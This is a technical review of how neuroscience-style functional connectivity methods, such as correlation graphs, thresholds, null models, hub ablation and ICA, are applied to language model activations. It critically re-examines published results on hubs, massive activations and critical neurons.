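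The standard calculation of partial correlation inverts the correlation matrix, so it fails when the text has fewer tokens than the layer has units. The graphical lasso, which favours solutions where most partial correlations are zero, can still give an estimate. Partial correlation can also create false edges. If X and Z are independent but both drive Y, and each correlates with Y at 0.6, then holding Y constant gives X and Z a partial correlation of −0.36/0.64 = −0.56. In a graph that includes several transformer layers, for example, two unrelated units in layer 3 may get an edge because both feed a unit in layer 4.

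Neuroscientists also face the problem of shared input, along with shared measurement noise. In *Model connectivity*, Meschke, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues analysed fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories, and grouped 20,484 points on the surface of the brain in two ways. For functional connectivity, they grouped points with correlated signals. For what they call model connectivity, they fitted a linear model to each point to predict its signal from the sounds and meanings of the words in the story, then grouped points whose models had similar weights for the meanings.

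Functional connectivity produced 14 networks and model connectivity produced 12. To test each network, Meschke and colleagues averaged the meaning weights of its points and used the average to predict brain activity in a separate part of the data. Six of the functional-connectivity networks and 11 of the model-connectivity networks gave significant predictions in at least seven of the nine participants. The test favours model connectivity because it uses the same kind of weights that defined the model-connectivity networks. A network in early auditory cortex, for example, could respond reliably to the sound of a story and still fail a test based on meaning.

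Their other result does not have this weakness. They correlated the signal quality of each point with the average signal quality of its network. The correlation was 0.63 for functional connectivity and 0.08 for model connectivity, so functional connectivity had partly grouped points by how noisy their recordings were.

Recordings from a language model have no such noise. But a correlation between two units still does not identify the signal they share. The approach of Meschke and colleagues could help. A researcher could predict each unit's activity from known properties of the tokens, such as their frequency, part of speech and position in the text. Units whose predictions use similar weights respond to similar properties. The researcher could also subtract the predictions from the activity and correlate what remains, to see which edges these properties do not explain.

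### Choosing a threshold

A correlation matrix has a value for every pair of units, so the initial graph connects every unit to every other. Researchers usually make the graph sparser by applying a threshold, keeping either all correlations above a fixed value, such as 0.5, or a fixed share of the strongest, such as the top 1%. Masuda and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to choose either number, and that the results are often sensitive to the choice.

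A fixed correlation threshold gives some graphs more edges than others. A graph with more edges generally has shorter paths and higher clustering, however it is organized. If a model's units correlate more strongly on computer code than on news, the code graph will have shorter paths simply because it has more edges.

Keeping a fixed share of edges avoids this, but it always produces a graph, even from noise. Suppose the 768 units of a GPT-2 layer were unrelated over 256 independent tokens. A threshold of 0.5 would almost certainly leave no edges. Keeping the strongest 1% would leave 2,945 edges, with absolute correlations of about 0.16 or more. A fixed share also hides whether the units correlate more strongly on some texts than on others.

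Neither kind of threshold reliably removes indirect connections. Masuda and colleagues give an example in which three nodes have two direct connections, with correlations of 0.7 and 0.6, which produce an indirect connection with a correlation of 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 removes only the indirect connection. But if another three nodes in the same graph have direct correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 and an indirect one of 0.2, this threshold removes all three connections. Lowering it enough to keep the direct ones would also keep the indirect connection in the first group.

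Some results hold even when thresholding removes most of the edges. Zheng and colleagues used graphs from three small models to predict perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. With all edges, their predictors explained 85–91% of the variance in perplexity between texts. Removing 90% of the edges barely reduced accuracy, and with only 1% left, the predictors still explained more than 60% of the variance. He and colleagues similarly found that accuracy changed little when they kept between 1% and 20% of the edges. The strongest correlations evidently contain most of the information useful for these predictions. But a predictor can reach similar accuracy from different sets of edges, so these results do not show that the same hubs or communities would appear at every threshold. To test this, a researcher can repeat the analysis over a range of thresholds and report how the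 hubs and communities change.

### Summaries over all thresholds

Songdechakraiwut and Wu record how the graph changes across all thresholds instead of choosing one. They begin with a complete graph of absolute correlations and raise the threshold from zero, removing edges from weakest to strongest. Each removed edge either breaks a cycle or splits a connected piece of the graph in two.

For example, let A and B correlate at 0.9, B and C at 0.7, and A and C at 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the edge between A and C disappears, which breaks the only cycle. At 0.7, C separates from the others, and at 0.9, A and B separate too. The summary is two sorted lists: the values at which pieces split (0.7 and 0.9) and the values at which cycles break (0.5). The edges in the first list form the maximum spanning tree, which connects all *n* nodes with *n* − 1 edges and has the largest possible total correlation.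 To compare two graphs with the same number of nodes, Songdechakraiwut and Wu match the entries of their lists in order and measure the differences. The comparison takes about a second for graphs with thousands of nodes and millions of edges.

They tested the method on small image classifiers, not language models. On each of three image datasets they trained 80 networks, 20 with each of three common techniques against overfitting and 20 with none. They sorted each set of 80 graphs into four clusters without using the technique labels, and measured purity, the share of networks that belong to the most common type in their cluster. Their method scored 0.78 on handwritten digits, 0.87 on pictures of clothing and 0.88 on colour photographs. Comparing the correlation matrices entry by entry scored 0.32, 0.34 and 0.51, probably because unit 5 in one network does not correspond to unit 5 in another.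 This mismatch does not affect the sorted lists. An older topological method, too slow for large graphs, scored higher on the photographs, at 0.98.

In a second experiment, they made a separate graph for each class of image, such as each digit, and clustered the graphs to see whether those of the same class grouped together. Purity, the share of graphs that belong to the most common class in their cluster, was between 0.46 and 0.57. They compare this with 0.1 for random clustering, but counting the most common class in each cluster raises the chance level to about 0.2 for ten clusters of 20 graphs.

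It is less clear that the method measures the pattern of connections. The digit networks have 192 hidden units and so 18,336 correlations, with 191 in the first list and 18,145 in the second. A training technique that made all correlations stronger would change both lists even if the pattern stayed the same. Comparing one sorted list of all the correlations would test this, but Songdechakraiwut and Wu don't include it among their six comparison methods. They also suggest that cycles may be related to feedback. Feedback can't explain the cycles in a feedforward network, which has no feedback. Three units that read the same input are enough to form a cycle.

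### Why correlation graphs cluster

In a random graph, edges from A to B and from B to C reveal nothing about whether A is connected to C. In a correlation graph they do, because the three correlations constrain each other:

*ρ*_AC ≥ *ρ*_AB · *ρ*_BC − √[(1 − *ρ*_AB²)(1 − *ρ*_BC²)]

If neurons A and B correlate at 0.8, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.28. This follows from treating each neuron's activations, minus their mean, as a vector with one coordinate per token. The correlation between two neurons is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If A and C are both 37 degrees from B, they can be at most 74 degrees from each other, and the cosine of 74 degrees is about 0.28.

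This minimum is too low to guarantee an edge between A and C at a threshold of 0.5. An edge is guaranteed if A and C each have a correlation above 0.87 with B. In practice, the third correlation is usually well above the minimum, so triangles are common even when the other two are below 0.87. Since the clustering coefficient counts triangles, it is high in correlation graphs for reasons unrelated to how the system is organized.

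*On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore, 2012) showed that correlation networks are inherently more clustered than random networks and therefore more likely to count as small worlds. According to *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, they found this even for independent processes. This happens because chance correlations have the same geometric constraints as real ones. Partial correlation has the opposite bias, producing networks that are less clustered than random ones. Zalesky and colleagues still recommend correlation, provided that researchers compare the results with null networks that have the same built-in structure. Using such null networks made their own estimates of small-world organization more conservative.

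The bias also appears when the units are connected at random. Hlinka, Hartman and Paluš (2012), in *Small-world topology of functional connectivity in randomly connected dynamical systems*, simulated 100 units and linked each pair with a probability of 0.1. At each step, a unit's activity depended on its own previous value, the previous values of its neighbours, and noise. They correlated the units' activity over 300 steps and set the threshold so that the correlation graph had as many edges as there were links between units.

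| Measure | Random wiring | Correlation graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.108 | 0.236 | 2.18 |
| Mean path length | 2.157 | 2.308 | 1.07 |

The small-world index is the first ratio divided by the second, or 2.04. By convention, a value well above 1 indicates a small-world network, but this system's wiring had no small-world structure.

Longer recordings do not remove the bias. It remained when Hlinka and colleagues calculated the correlations exactly, as if the series were infinitely long, for systems of up to 500 units. It was usually strongest in sparse graphs, where the small-world index could reach the hundreds. Many of those graphs were in separate pieces, which makes path length hard to interpret, but the index still reached about 10 in graphs that were in one piece. Published indices for real networks range from about 1.5 to several tens, so the bias is large enough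 to account for many of them. A small-world index for a language model's correlation graph therefore means little without a suitable null model, and short paths in the graph are not evidence that information travels quickly between units.

### Null models

A null model shows what value a measure takes when the claimed structure is absent. Each null model preserves some properties of the data and destroys others, so a study may need several.

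| Null model | What it preserves | What a clear difference from it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired graph | Every node's degree | That the degrees alone explain the result |
| Tokens shuffled separately for each unit | Each unit's values | Chance correlations between independent units |
| Phases randomized separately for each unit | How slowly each unit's activity varies | Chance correlations between slowly varying series |
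| Noise with matched covariance statistics | The overall level and spread of the covariances | That any matrix with covariances of this size would give the result |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the text | That these alone explain the result |

**Rewiring a graph** means repeatedly picking two edges and swapping their ends, so that A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B. Rewired graphs are the usual null model for physical networks, but rewiring destroys the triangles that correlation creates. Zalesky and colleagues consider this null model unsuitable for some measures in correlation networks, and Hlinka and colleagues found that it weakened the small-world bias without removing it. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) notes that no earlier null model for correlation matrices was designed to preserve strength, the weighted counterpart of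 degree.

**Shuffling tokens** works only if each unit gets a different order. This null model is easy to reject in a language model, because all units respond to the same text and are almost never independent. Hlinka and colleagues make a similar objection to null models built from independent series. Rejecting such a model shows that the units depend on each other in some way, but the pattern of dependence could still be random.

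**Randomizing phases** matters when successive values resemble each other, because such series can correlate more strongly by chance. The researcher splits each series into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount that differs between units, and adds the waves up again. *Spurious modular structure in functional brain networks* (2018) shows that a standard fMRI analysis with a band-pass filter, which removes the fastest and slowest variation, can yield highly modular graphs from independent signals. Smoothing a language model's activations has a similar effect. For unrelated units and 1,024 independent tokens, averaging over windows of 16 tokens raises the typical size of a chance correlation from 0.03 to about 0.10. Phase randomization also spreads out rare, very large activations. If a unit has many of these, the researcher can instead shift its whole series by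 a random number of tokens and move the values pushed past the end to the beginning.

**Covariance-matched noise** can mean random series with the same covariance matrix as the data, or random covariance matrices that match only summary statistics. The random series give the same correlation graph as the data, apart from sampling error, so they can test measures that depend on token order or nonlinear relations, but not hubs or communities in the graph. Testing those requires the random matrices. The Hirschberger–Qi–Steuer algorithm generates them by matching statistics such as the mean and variance of the off-diagonal entries. These matrices have the built-in transitivity of correlations but not the specific pattern in the data. *Constructing networks by filtering correlation matrices* (2019) uses a null model to build the network itself. Its algorithm, Scola, filters out trivial causes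 of correlation that the researcher includes in the null model, such as a trend common to all nodes.

**An untrained network** has the same architecture as the model but random weights. Running it on the same texts shows how much structure comes from the architecture and the texts alone. Word frequency can have a large effect. Suppose that five common tokens, such as "the" and the comma, each make up 5% of a text of 1,024 tokens, and that every other token occurs once. In an untrained model, each distinct token starts as a random vector. Ignoring position, the correlations between residual dimensions at this stage have a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.03 if all the tokens were different. Shuffling the tokens separately for each unit would remove this effect, because the repeated values would no longer line up across units.

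Hlinka and colleagues describe building a proper test for small-world structure as an open problem, because the size of the bias depends on the underlying connections, which are mostly unknown in a brain. In a language model the connections are known, and a researcher can replace them and run the model again. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix is also useful, because training may change the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. If the shuffled model has the same clustering as the trained one, the arrangement of the weights does not explain the clustering.

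## Finding hubs and testing them by ablation

Researchers usually identify the hubs of a correlation graph by degree. If the graph keeps all its edges, a unit's degree is the sum of its absolute correlations with every other unit in the layer. Zheng and colleagues ranked residual dimensions this way and zeroed the top ones to see how much the model's performance dropped. They also tested whether the graph as a whole contains information about that performance.

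### Predicting perplexity from the graph

Zheng and colleagues trained a small network, or probe, to predict perplexity from the correlation matrix, using 8,308 of GPT-2's graphs for training and another 2,076 for testing. In the graph version of the probe, every unit starts with its own learned vector. The probe replaces this vector with a weighted sum of all the units' vectors, using the unit's correlations as weights. It then predicts perplexity from the average and the maximum over all units.

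The best probe on GPT-2's graphs explained 91% of the variance in perplexity across new texts, while a probe on its activations explained 39%. In an earlier version of the paper, a linear probe on the graphs explained 80% and a nonlinear one 85%, so a linear probe can extract most of the information.

The comparison with activations gives the graph probe an advantage. The activation probe apparently received one average value per unit, which is 768 numbers for a layer of GPT-2, whereas the correlation matrix has 294,528 distinct entries. Averaging also discards how each unit varies from token to token, which is the information correlations are computed from. The result therefore shows that the units' joint variation predicts perplexity better than their averages do, but not that relations between units matter more than the activity of single units. A fairer baseline would give the probe each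 unit's variance or the whole sequence of activations. Input size probably doesn't fully explain the graph probe's better result, since a probe still works fairly well on only the strongest 1% of edges. But those edges differ from text to text, so the probe can also learn from which edges are present.

A baseline made from the text alone is just as important. Zheng and colleagues ran their probe on early training checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models released with many intermediate versions. After eight training steps, the probe could predict perplexity to a meaningful degree, even though average perplexity was still 43,000 for the 160M model and 29,000 for the 410M model. After more than 143,000 steps, it had fallen to 21 and 14. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models first establish an informative topology and then build their language ability on it.

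Word frequency is a simpler possible explanation. A model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a perplexity of about 50,000, so after eight steps these models had learned very little. Language models learn early which tokens are common, and from then on they have lower perplexity on texts with many common tokens. Those repeated tokens also affect the correlation matrix, even in an untrained network. A probe could therefore predict perplexity from how often the text repeats common words. If word counts and text length predict perplexity nearly as well as the graph does, the graph adds little to the prediction.

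The same problem affects a comparison between models. Zheng and colleagues trained pairs of probes to give similar summaries of two models' graphs for the same text. When they matched GPT-2 with Pythia-160M, the correct text ranked above 92% of the wrong ones on average, compared with 87% for Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B and 97–99% for a model matched with itself. They conclude that different models develop similar topologies, but the probes only have to recognize a text, and two unrelated systems would score well if both graphs reflected its length and vocabulary.

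### Hubs that recur in every text

The hubs are mostly the same from text to text. Of the 50 units with the highest degree, nearly 40 recurred in every text that Zheng and colleagues examined. Two random lists of 50 from a layer with 768 units would share about three. The rest of the graph is stable too. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, Zheng and colleagues averaged the graphs of questions from each of ten academic subjects, and all pairs of averages correlated above 0.9. The averages for mathematics, physics and engineering correlated above 0.98 with each other but below 0.95 with law.

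Some stability is unavoidable, because every text passes through the same weights and shares many common words with other texts. Testing an untrained model would show how much stability these two facts produce. Massive activations are a more specific rival explanation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) found that a few residual dimensions take values thousands of times larger than typical activations, usually at the first token and sometimes at a few others, such as the first full stop. These values stay nearly the same whatever the text, and the model uses them as a kind of constant.

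One such token is enough to make two unrelated units correlate strongly, as in the earlier example of two units with the value 100. More generally, suppose that unit *i* has the value *mᵢ* at the first of *T* tokens and otherwise varies independently of all other units, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its expected correlation with a unit *j* of the same kind is approximately

*ρᵢⱼ* ≈ *mᵢmⱼ* / √[(*T* + *mᵢ*²)(*T* + *mⱼ*²)]

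Massive activations create conspicuous hubs when the first token is also somewhat unusual for many other units. In an invented example, a layer has 768 units, the text has 512 tokens, and eight units have the value 100 at the first token. If the other 760 units are unremarkable there, the eight have a degree of about 33, while the rest have a degree of about 27, which comes entirely from chance correlations. In a real layer, genuine correlations could easily hide a gap that small. If the other units instead have the value 5 at the first token, each of them correlates with the eight at 0.21, and the eight have a degree of about 167 and the rest about 42.

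This mechanism can produce more hubs than there are massive activations. In the formula, all of a unit's expected correlations grow with the magnitude of its value at the first token, so units with larger magnitudes rank higher by degree. If the model's state at the first token is similar in every text, the list of top hubs will be similar too, even if it contains 50 units.

Since Zheng and colleagues include the first token in their correlations, many of their hubs may be units with unusual values on that token. A researcher can test this by removing the first token and any others with extreme values, recalculating the degrees and counting how many of the 50 hubs remain. Rank correlations are a useful second check.

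### Degree and community size

Degree has another weakness in correlation graphs. Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013) used brain data to argue, in *Evidence for Hubs in Human Functional Brain Networks*, that units may have high degree simply because they belong to large communities. If 400 units follow the same signal, each has a degree of about 400, even if none of them is important to the rest of the network.

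For example, suppose a thresholded graph has communities of 400, 100 and 100 units, and every unit has edges to all the others in its community. One additional unit has edges to 50 units in each community. Its degree is 150, so it ranks below all 400 members of the largest community, even though it is the only unit with edges to more than one group. But its participation coefficient is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.67, while the coefficient for all the others is practically zero. Power and colleagues recommended this measure for finding hubs. They also looked for places in the brain where several communities lie close together, but residual dimensions have no location, so that method has no obvious equivalent in a language model.

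The participation coefficient can also be misleading if a graph keeps all its edges, because weak correlations with a large community can add up. Suppose a unit in a community of 50 correlates at 0.4 with each of the other members and at 0.05 with each unit in another community of 400. Its correlations sum to 19.6 inside its community and 20 outside. Its participation coefficient is therefore about 0.5, the maximum for two communities, even though each of its outside correlations is weak. Researchers should therefore apply a threshold to the edges or compare the coefficient with a null model.

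Zheng and colleagues rank units by degree alone, and noted in the earlier version that they had not yet identified structures such as modularity in their graphs. A high participation coefficient would make their hubs more interesting, but because it is calculated from correlations, it would not show whether the model causally depends on these units.

### Zeroing the hubs

Zheng and colleagues tested this by setting the top 1% of units by degree to zero. In GPT-2, zeroing high-degree units raised perplexity up to 263-fold, far more than zeroing low-degree ones. They also tested five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Accuracy fell by 45.4% to 69.8%, with larger drops in larger models. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen units reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

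The drops are almost certainly relative to each model's original accuracy, so the larger drops in larger models may not mean that those models depend more on their hubs. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives an accuracy of 47.5% for the smallest base model. A loss of 45.4 percentage points would leave it at about 2%, when guessing would give 25%. The last column shows the relative drop for each model if its accuracy fell exactly to the guessing level.

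| Qwen2.5 base model | Published MMLU accuracy | Relative drop to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 47.5% | 47% |
| 1.5B | 60.9% | 59% |
| 3B | 65.6% | 62% |
| 7B | 74.2% | 66% |
| 14B | 79.7% | 69% |

The calculated range of 47–69% is close to the reported 45.4–69.8%, given that the two teams ran the test differently. So the ablation probably reduced all five models to guessing, and the larger models lost more only because they started with higher scores.

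The result is still important because the top 1% is only nine of 896 units in the 0.5B model and 51 of 5,120 in the 14B model. But once a model is guessing, its accuracy cannot fall much further, so the test can't show whether one model depends on its hubs more than another, or whether ablating just two of the nine units would have been enough.

Massive activations could also explain the damage. Sun and colleagues found that setting a few of these values to zero destroys a model's ability to predict text, while fixing them at their average leaves performance almost unchanged. If the top 1% includes these dimensions, zeroing it will disable the model whatever role the other hubs have. Random units are a weak control. If eight of 768 dimensions have massive activations, a random choice of eight will contain none of them about 92% of the time, so the random ablations will usually look harmless.

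### Hubs in vision-language models

He et al. used a stricter control in their study of models that process images and text. For each pair of an image and a question, they zeroed 1% of the units in a layer, chosen by degree, by activation magnitude or at random. They then measured accuracy on two tasks, counting objects in artificial scenes and recognizing what a photograph shows. Zeroing the units with the highest degree reduced accuracy the most in both InternVL3-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The effect was strongest around layer 11 in InternVL3-1B and at layer 0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

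This would count against massive activations only if a ranking by magnitude would also find them, which depends on how the researcher measures magnitude. In the 512-token example, a unit with one value of 100 has an average absolute activation of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary unit. A unit twice as active as the ordinary one throughout the text would rank well above both. A ranking by each unit's largest value would find the massive activations reliably. The result for layer 0 is harder to attribute to massive activations, because Sun and colleagues found that they usually appear only after the first few layers.

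He and colleagues also examined how often the same units were in the top 1% for different inputs. Hubs of the joint graph recurred more often than hubs of the separate image and text graphs, and more often than the units with the largest activations. He and colleagues regard the recurring hubs as persistent structural centres of multimodal processing. However, a joint graph also connects units just because their average activity differs between image and text tokens. If the same units differ most for every input, that alone could make the joint hubs recur more often.

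In another experiment, He and colleagues intervened on a strong edge by replacing one unit's activity with its partner's activity, the reverse of its partner's activity, or random values. Copying the partner's activity did little harm and sometimes slightly improved accuracy. Random values reduced accuracy moderately, and reversed activity reduced it the most. They conclude that the coordination between the two units matters.

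We would expect the same order from the size of the changes alone. If both units have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, replacing the first unit's activity with its partner's produces a mean squared change of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Random values with the same variance produce a change of 2, and the partner's activity with its sign reversed produces 2 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. A model that was sensitive to the first unit but not to its partner would give the same ranking. To test whether the correlation matters, a researcher would have to compare changes of equal size that either preserve or break it.

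Finally, He and colleagues scaled the activity of a few hubs up or down. In InternVL3-1B, they scaled only unit 62 in layer 11. Even small changes reduced accuracy substantially, and it made little difference whether they amplified or weakened the unit. The unit's values at each token would show whether it is a massive activation.

### Models that a few units can disable

Other researchers have searched directly for the smallest set of units whose removal breaks a model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, tested 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to each model's input 100 times and ranked all units by how much their activations changed on average. They then zeroed the units one at a time from the top of the ranking until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. They used a single 30-token text for the search and measured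 the damage on two large text collections.

They needed between 3 and 45 units per model. Four of their results on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, show how much the damage varies:

| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |
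| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The paper's abstract reports a perplexity increase of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72B model, but that figure is for Gemma-7B. Perplexity in Qwen2.5-72B rose by about three orders of magnitude. Qin and colleagues also report over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model. That count must include more than MLP neurons, since the model has only about 2.4 million of them.

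In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing all four critical units raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million, while zeroing any three of them raised it to 25 at most. Testing units one at a time would therefore have missed them. Hub studies can miss important units in the same way, because a hub that seems unimportant when ablated alone may be one of several units that can replace each other.

Most of the critical units are outputs of *W*₂, the matrix that returns an MLP block's values to the residual stream, and they tend to lie in the first and last layers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight from such a matrix can cripple a model, and that these weights produce extremely large activations. Several of Qin and colleagues' findings fit well with the critical units being massive activations. The same units came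 up for every text of more than ten tokens, in five languages, and after further training. The ranking also favours large values because it uses the absolute change in activation. A unit with a value of 1,000 can change by hundreds, but a unit that stays between −1 and 1 cannot.

Qin and colleagues argue that the units are more than outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same when they ran the models at three levels of numerical precision. This rules out a rounding error but not massive activations, which are real values and equally large at any precision. A better argument is that zeroing up to 1,000 units with the largest activations did far less damage than zeroing the few critical ones, but this result, too, depends on how they averaged the activations over tokens.

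The number of critical units also depends on how researchers look for them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two vision-language models with 7 billion parameters. In LLaVA-1.5, zeroing five units in the gate part of the MLP blocks made the model produce only the token that ends an answer, for all ten types of object they tested. In InstructBLIP, they had to zero between 1,200 units (for pictures of cars) and 10,600 (for trains).

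InstructBLIP seems far more robust than LLaVA, but Lu and colleagues ranked the units differently in the two models. They ranked LLaVA's units by activation size alone, and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the unit would affect the model's output. Qin and colleagues found that ranking by gradient misses the critical units in language models. InstructBLIP may therefore have a similarly small set of critical units that the method ranked low. Using both rankings on both models would show whether it does.

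### Designing an ablation

Ablating a unit can remove more than the information it carries, depending on the value that replaces its activity. Zeroing a unit that normally varies between 99 and 101 removes a small variation and a large constant. If the model then fails, the loss of the constant is probably responsible. Replacing the activity with its mean removes only the variation, which is what correlations measure, so mean replacement is the more relevant test for a claim about functional connectivity.

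The mean used for ablation must suit the position in the text. If a unit has the value 100 at the first of 512 tokens and averages 0 at the others, its overall mean is about 0.2. Replacing the 100 with 0.2 is almost the same as zeroing the unit at that token. The researcher should calculate a separate mean for the first token and for any other token where massive activations occur. Another option is to insert the unit's activity from the same position in a different text, which keeps the values realistic.

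The control units should come from the same layer as the hubs and have a similar mean and variance, because random units usually have much smaller activations. In the invented layer with eight values of 100 and 760 values of 5 at the first token, the eight units make up 81% of the vector's squared length, while eight random units make up about 1% on average. Removing the eight also affects all the others, because RMSNorm rescales the vector and the remaining 760 values enter the next block 2.3 times as large as before. The model may fail because of this rescaling, even if the eight units didn't connect anything.

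If no ordinary unit is as large as the hubs, the researcher can instead subtract a vector of equal length in a random direction from the residual stream. Another useful test is to remove the known massive activations from the list of hubs and zero only the rest. If accuracy stays high, a few extreme dimensions caused the original collapse. If accuracy still falls to chance, and ablating other units of similar size does not have this effect, the evidence that the hubs matter is much stronger. The researcher should also run the ablation on different texts from those used to select the hubs, and increase the number of ablated units gradually to show where the model fails.

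The apparent damage from an ablation also depends on how the benchmark is scored. On MMLU, a disabled model typically still scores about 25%, because the test is commonly scored by taking whichever of the four answer letters the model rates highest. When Qin and colleagues disabled three models of 70 billion parameters or more, accuracy fell to exactly zero on seven benchmarks, including one with four answer options, evidently because the models had stopped giving usable answers. Either score can mean that the model has lost its ability to produce language, and an ablation that causes this reveals very little about what the units do.

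An ablation that impairs a specific ability is more informative than one that makes the whole model collapse. Lu and colleagues found that zeroing units in the vision components reduced the model's understanding of images without causing a collapse. They measured perplexity separately from how well the description matched the image, so they could distinguish a model that wrote fluently about the wrong object from one that no longer wrote coherent text.

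To look for subject-specific effects in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Zheng and colleagues fixed single units at values between −2 and 2 and recorded how many of the model's answers changed in each subject. Unit 894 in layer 12 had the most uneven effect they describe, changing 3.57 times as many answers in science and engineering as in social science. They call it a STEM neuron but describe the finding as preliminary. Each layer of this model has 896 units, so testing five values for every unit in one layer makes 4,480 comparisons, and some units will have a lopsided effect by chance. The ratio would be convincing if it held for a new set of questions, and if another unit of similar size mostly changed answers in social science.

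## Extracting functional networks with independent component analysis

Ranking units by degree scores each unit separately. To find sets of units that are active together, neuroscientists often use independent component analysis (ICA). ICA treats the recorded activity as a mixture of a few hidden signals and estimates how strongly each unit follows each signal. The units that follow one signal most strongly form a functional network. Liu and colleagues used ICA to look for these networks in three language models, then tested how well the models worked without the networks.

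### From a mixture to its sources

Suppose the matrix *X* has one row per unit and one column per token. The ICA model is

*X* = *AS*

Each row of *S* is a hidden signal, or source, with a value at every token. Each column of *A*, the mixing matrix, contains the weights of one source in the activity of each unit. A unit's activity at a token is therefore a weighted sum of the sources' values at that token. The researcher knows only *X*, so the algorithm has to estimate both *A* and *S*.

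The algorithm first whitens the data. It subtracts each unit's mean, finds the principal components, keeps the strongest ones and divides each by its standard deviation. The resulting signals are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Any rotation of them has the same two properties, so correlations can't show which rotation gives the sources.

ICA chooses the rotation by looking at the shape of the distributions. A mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a normal (Gaussian) distribution than the signals themselves, so the algorithm looks for directions that are as non-Gaussian as possible. One measure is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and large for a signal that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. If two independent sources have a variance of 1 and the same excess kurtosis *κ*, then a direction at an angle *θ* from the first source has an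 excess kurtosis of

*κ*(cos⁴*θ* + sin⁴*θ*)

A source that switches on at a random 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 95. An equal mixture of two such sources, at 45 degrees, has an excess kurtosis of about 48. Excess kurtosis is highest at 0 and 90 degrees, where each direction contains only one source. If both sources are normally distributed, excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so ICA can't separate them.

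FastICA, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues used, replaces kurtosis with a measure that is less sensitive to extreme values. It starts from a random direction *w* and repeatedly applies

*w* ← E[*z* · *g*(*w*ᵀ*z*)] − E[*g*′(*w*ᵀ*z*)] · *w*

Here *z* is the whitened data at one token, E is the average over tokens, and *g* is often the hyperbolic tangent. After each step, the algorithm rescales *w* to length 1 and keeps the directions for different sources perpendicular. It stops when the directions no longer change.

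Finally, the algorithm converts the result back to the original units to obtain *A*. Because the sources are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the weight of unit *i* for source *k* is

*aᵢₖ* = *σᵢρᵢₖ*

where *σᵢ* is the unit's standard deviation and *ρᵢₖ* is its correlation with the source. The researcher applies a threshold to these weights, and the units above it form the network.

The researcher also has to choose the number of components. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation*, warn that this choice can substantially change the results, and that the algorithm can settle on a solution that is only locally optimal. ICA returns the requested number of components even if the data contain fewer separate signals.

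### Independence over tokens or over units

Temporal ICA assumes that the sources' values over time are independent, so knowing how active one source is at a token doesn't help predict the others. Spatial ICA instead assumes independence between the maps, which hold each unit's weight in each network, so a unit's weight in one network gives no information about its weight in another. Transposing the data matrix switches between the two. Most fMRI studies use spatial ICA, but Liu and colleagues' method is temporal, because they treated the units' signals as the mixtures and took their networks from the mixing matrix.

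Temporal ICA allows networks to share many units. Spatial ICA allows their activity to correlate over time. *Decomposition of spontaneous brain activity into distinct fMRI co-activation patterns* notes that these correlations often occur between brain components covering regions active during tasks and those covering regions active at rest. Neither variant shows that the networks work separately. *A group model for stable multi-subject ICA on fMRI datasets* (Varoquaux, Sadaghiani and colleagues, 2010) points out that the algorithms do not guarantee independence and that researchers rarely check it. It also questions whether independence is the right criterion for brain networks, since no functional system is fully segregated.

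Rotating the residual stream also affects the two variants differently. Temporal ICA finds the same token-by-token signals in the rotated model, because whitening removes the original axes. But the weights in *A* change, so different units can pass the threshold. With spatial ICA, the signals can change too, because maps that are independent over one set of axes may not be independent over another.

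ICA can fail to converge on language model activations. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied FastICA to GPT-2's residual stream activations at a million token positions. Under the usual strict criterion, the algorithm converged in only two of the 12 layers. It converged in eight after they scaled the vector at each token to length 1, which limits the influence of tokens with very large activations.

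Liu and Han then drew 150 components at random from the converged components of three models, and expert annotators labeled 127 of them with high confidence. The annotators checked their labels with new prompts. One component scored −22.4 at "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework", but only −1.0 when the annotators replaced that word with "when". ICA can therefore find directions with a recognizable meaning. But Liu and Han had a million tokens for 768 dimensions, while Liu and colleagues had at most 1,024 tokens for GPT-2's 9,216 units when they decomposed single texts.

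### Ten templates

Liu and colleagues took texts from four datasets: news articles, Wikipedia entries, mathematics problems and computer code. They joined the recordings from 100 texts and used ICA to extract ten networks, which they called templates. They then analysed another 100 texts one at a time and compared the resulting networks with the templates.

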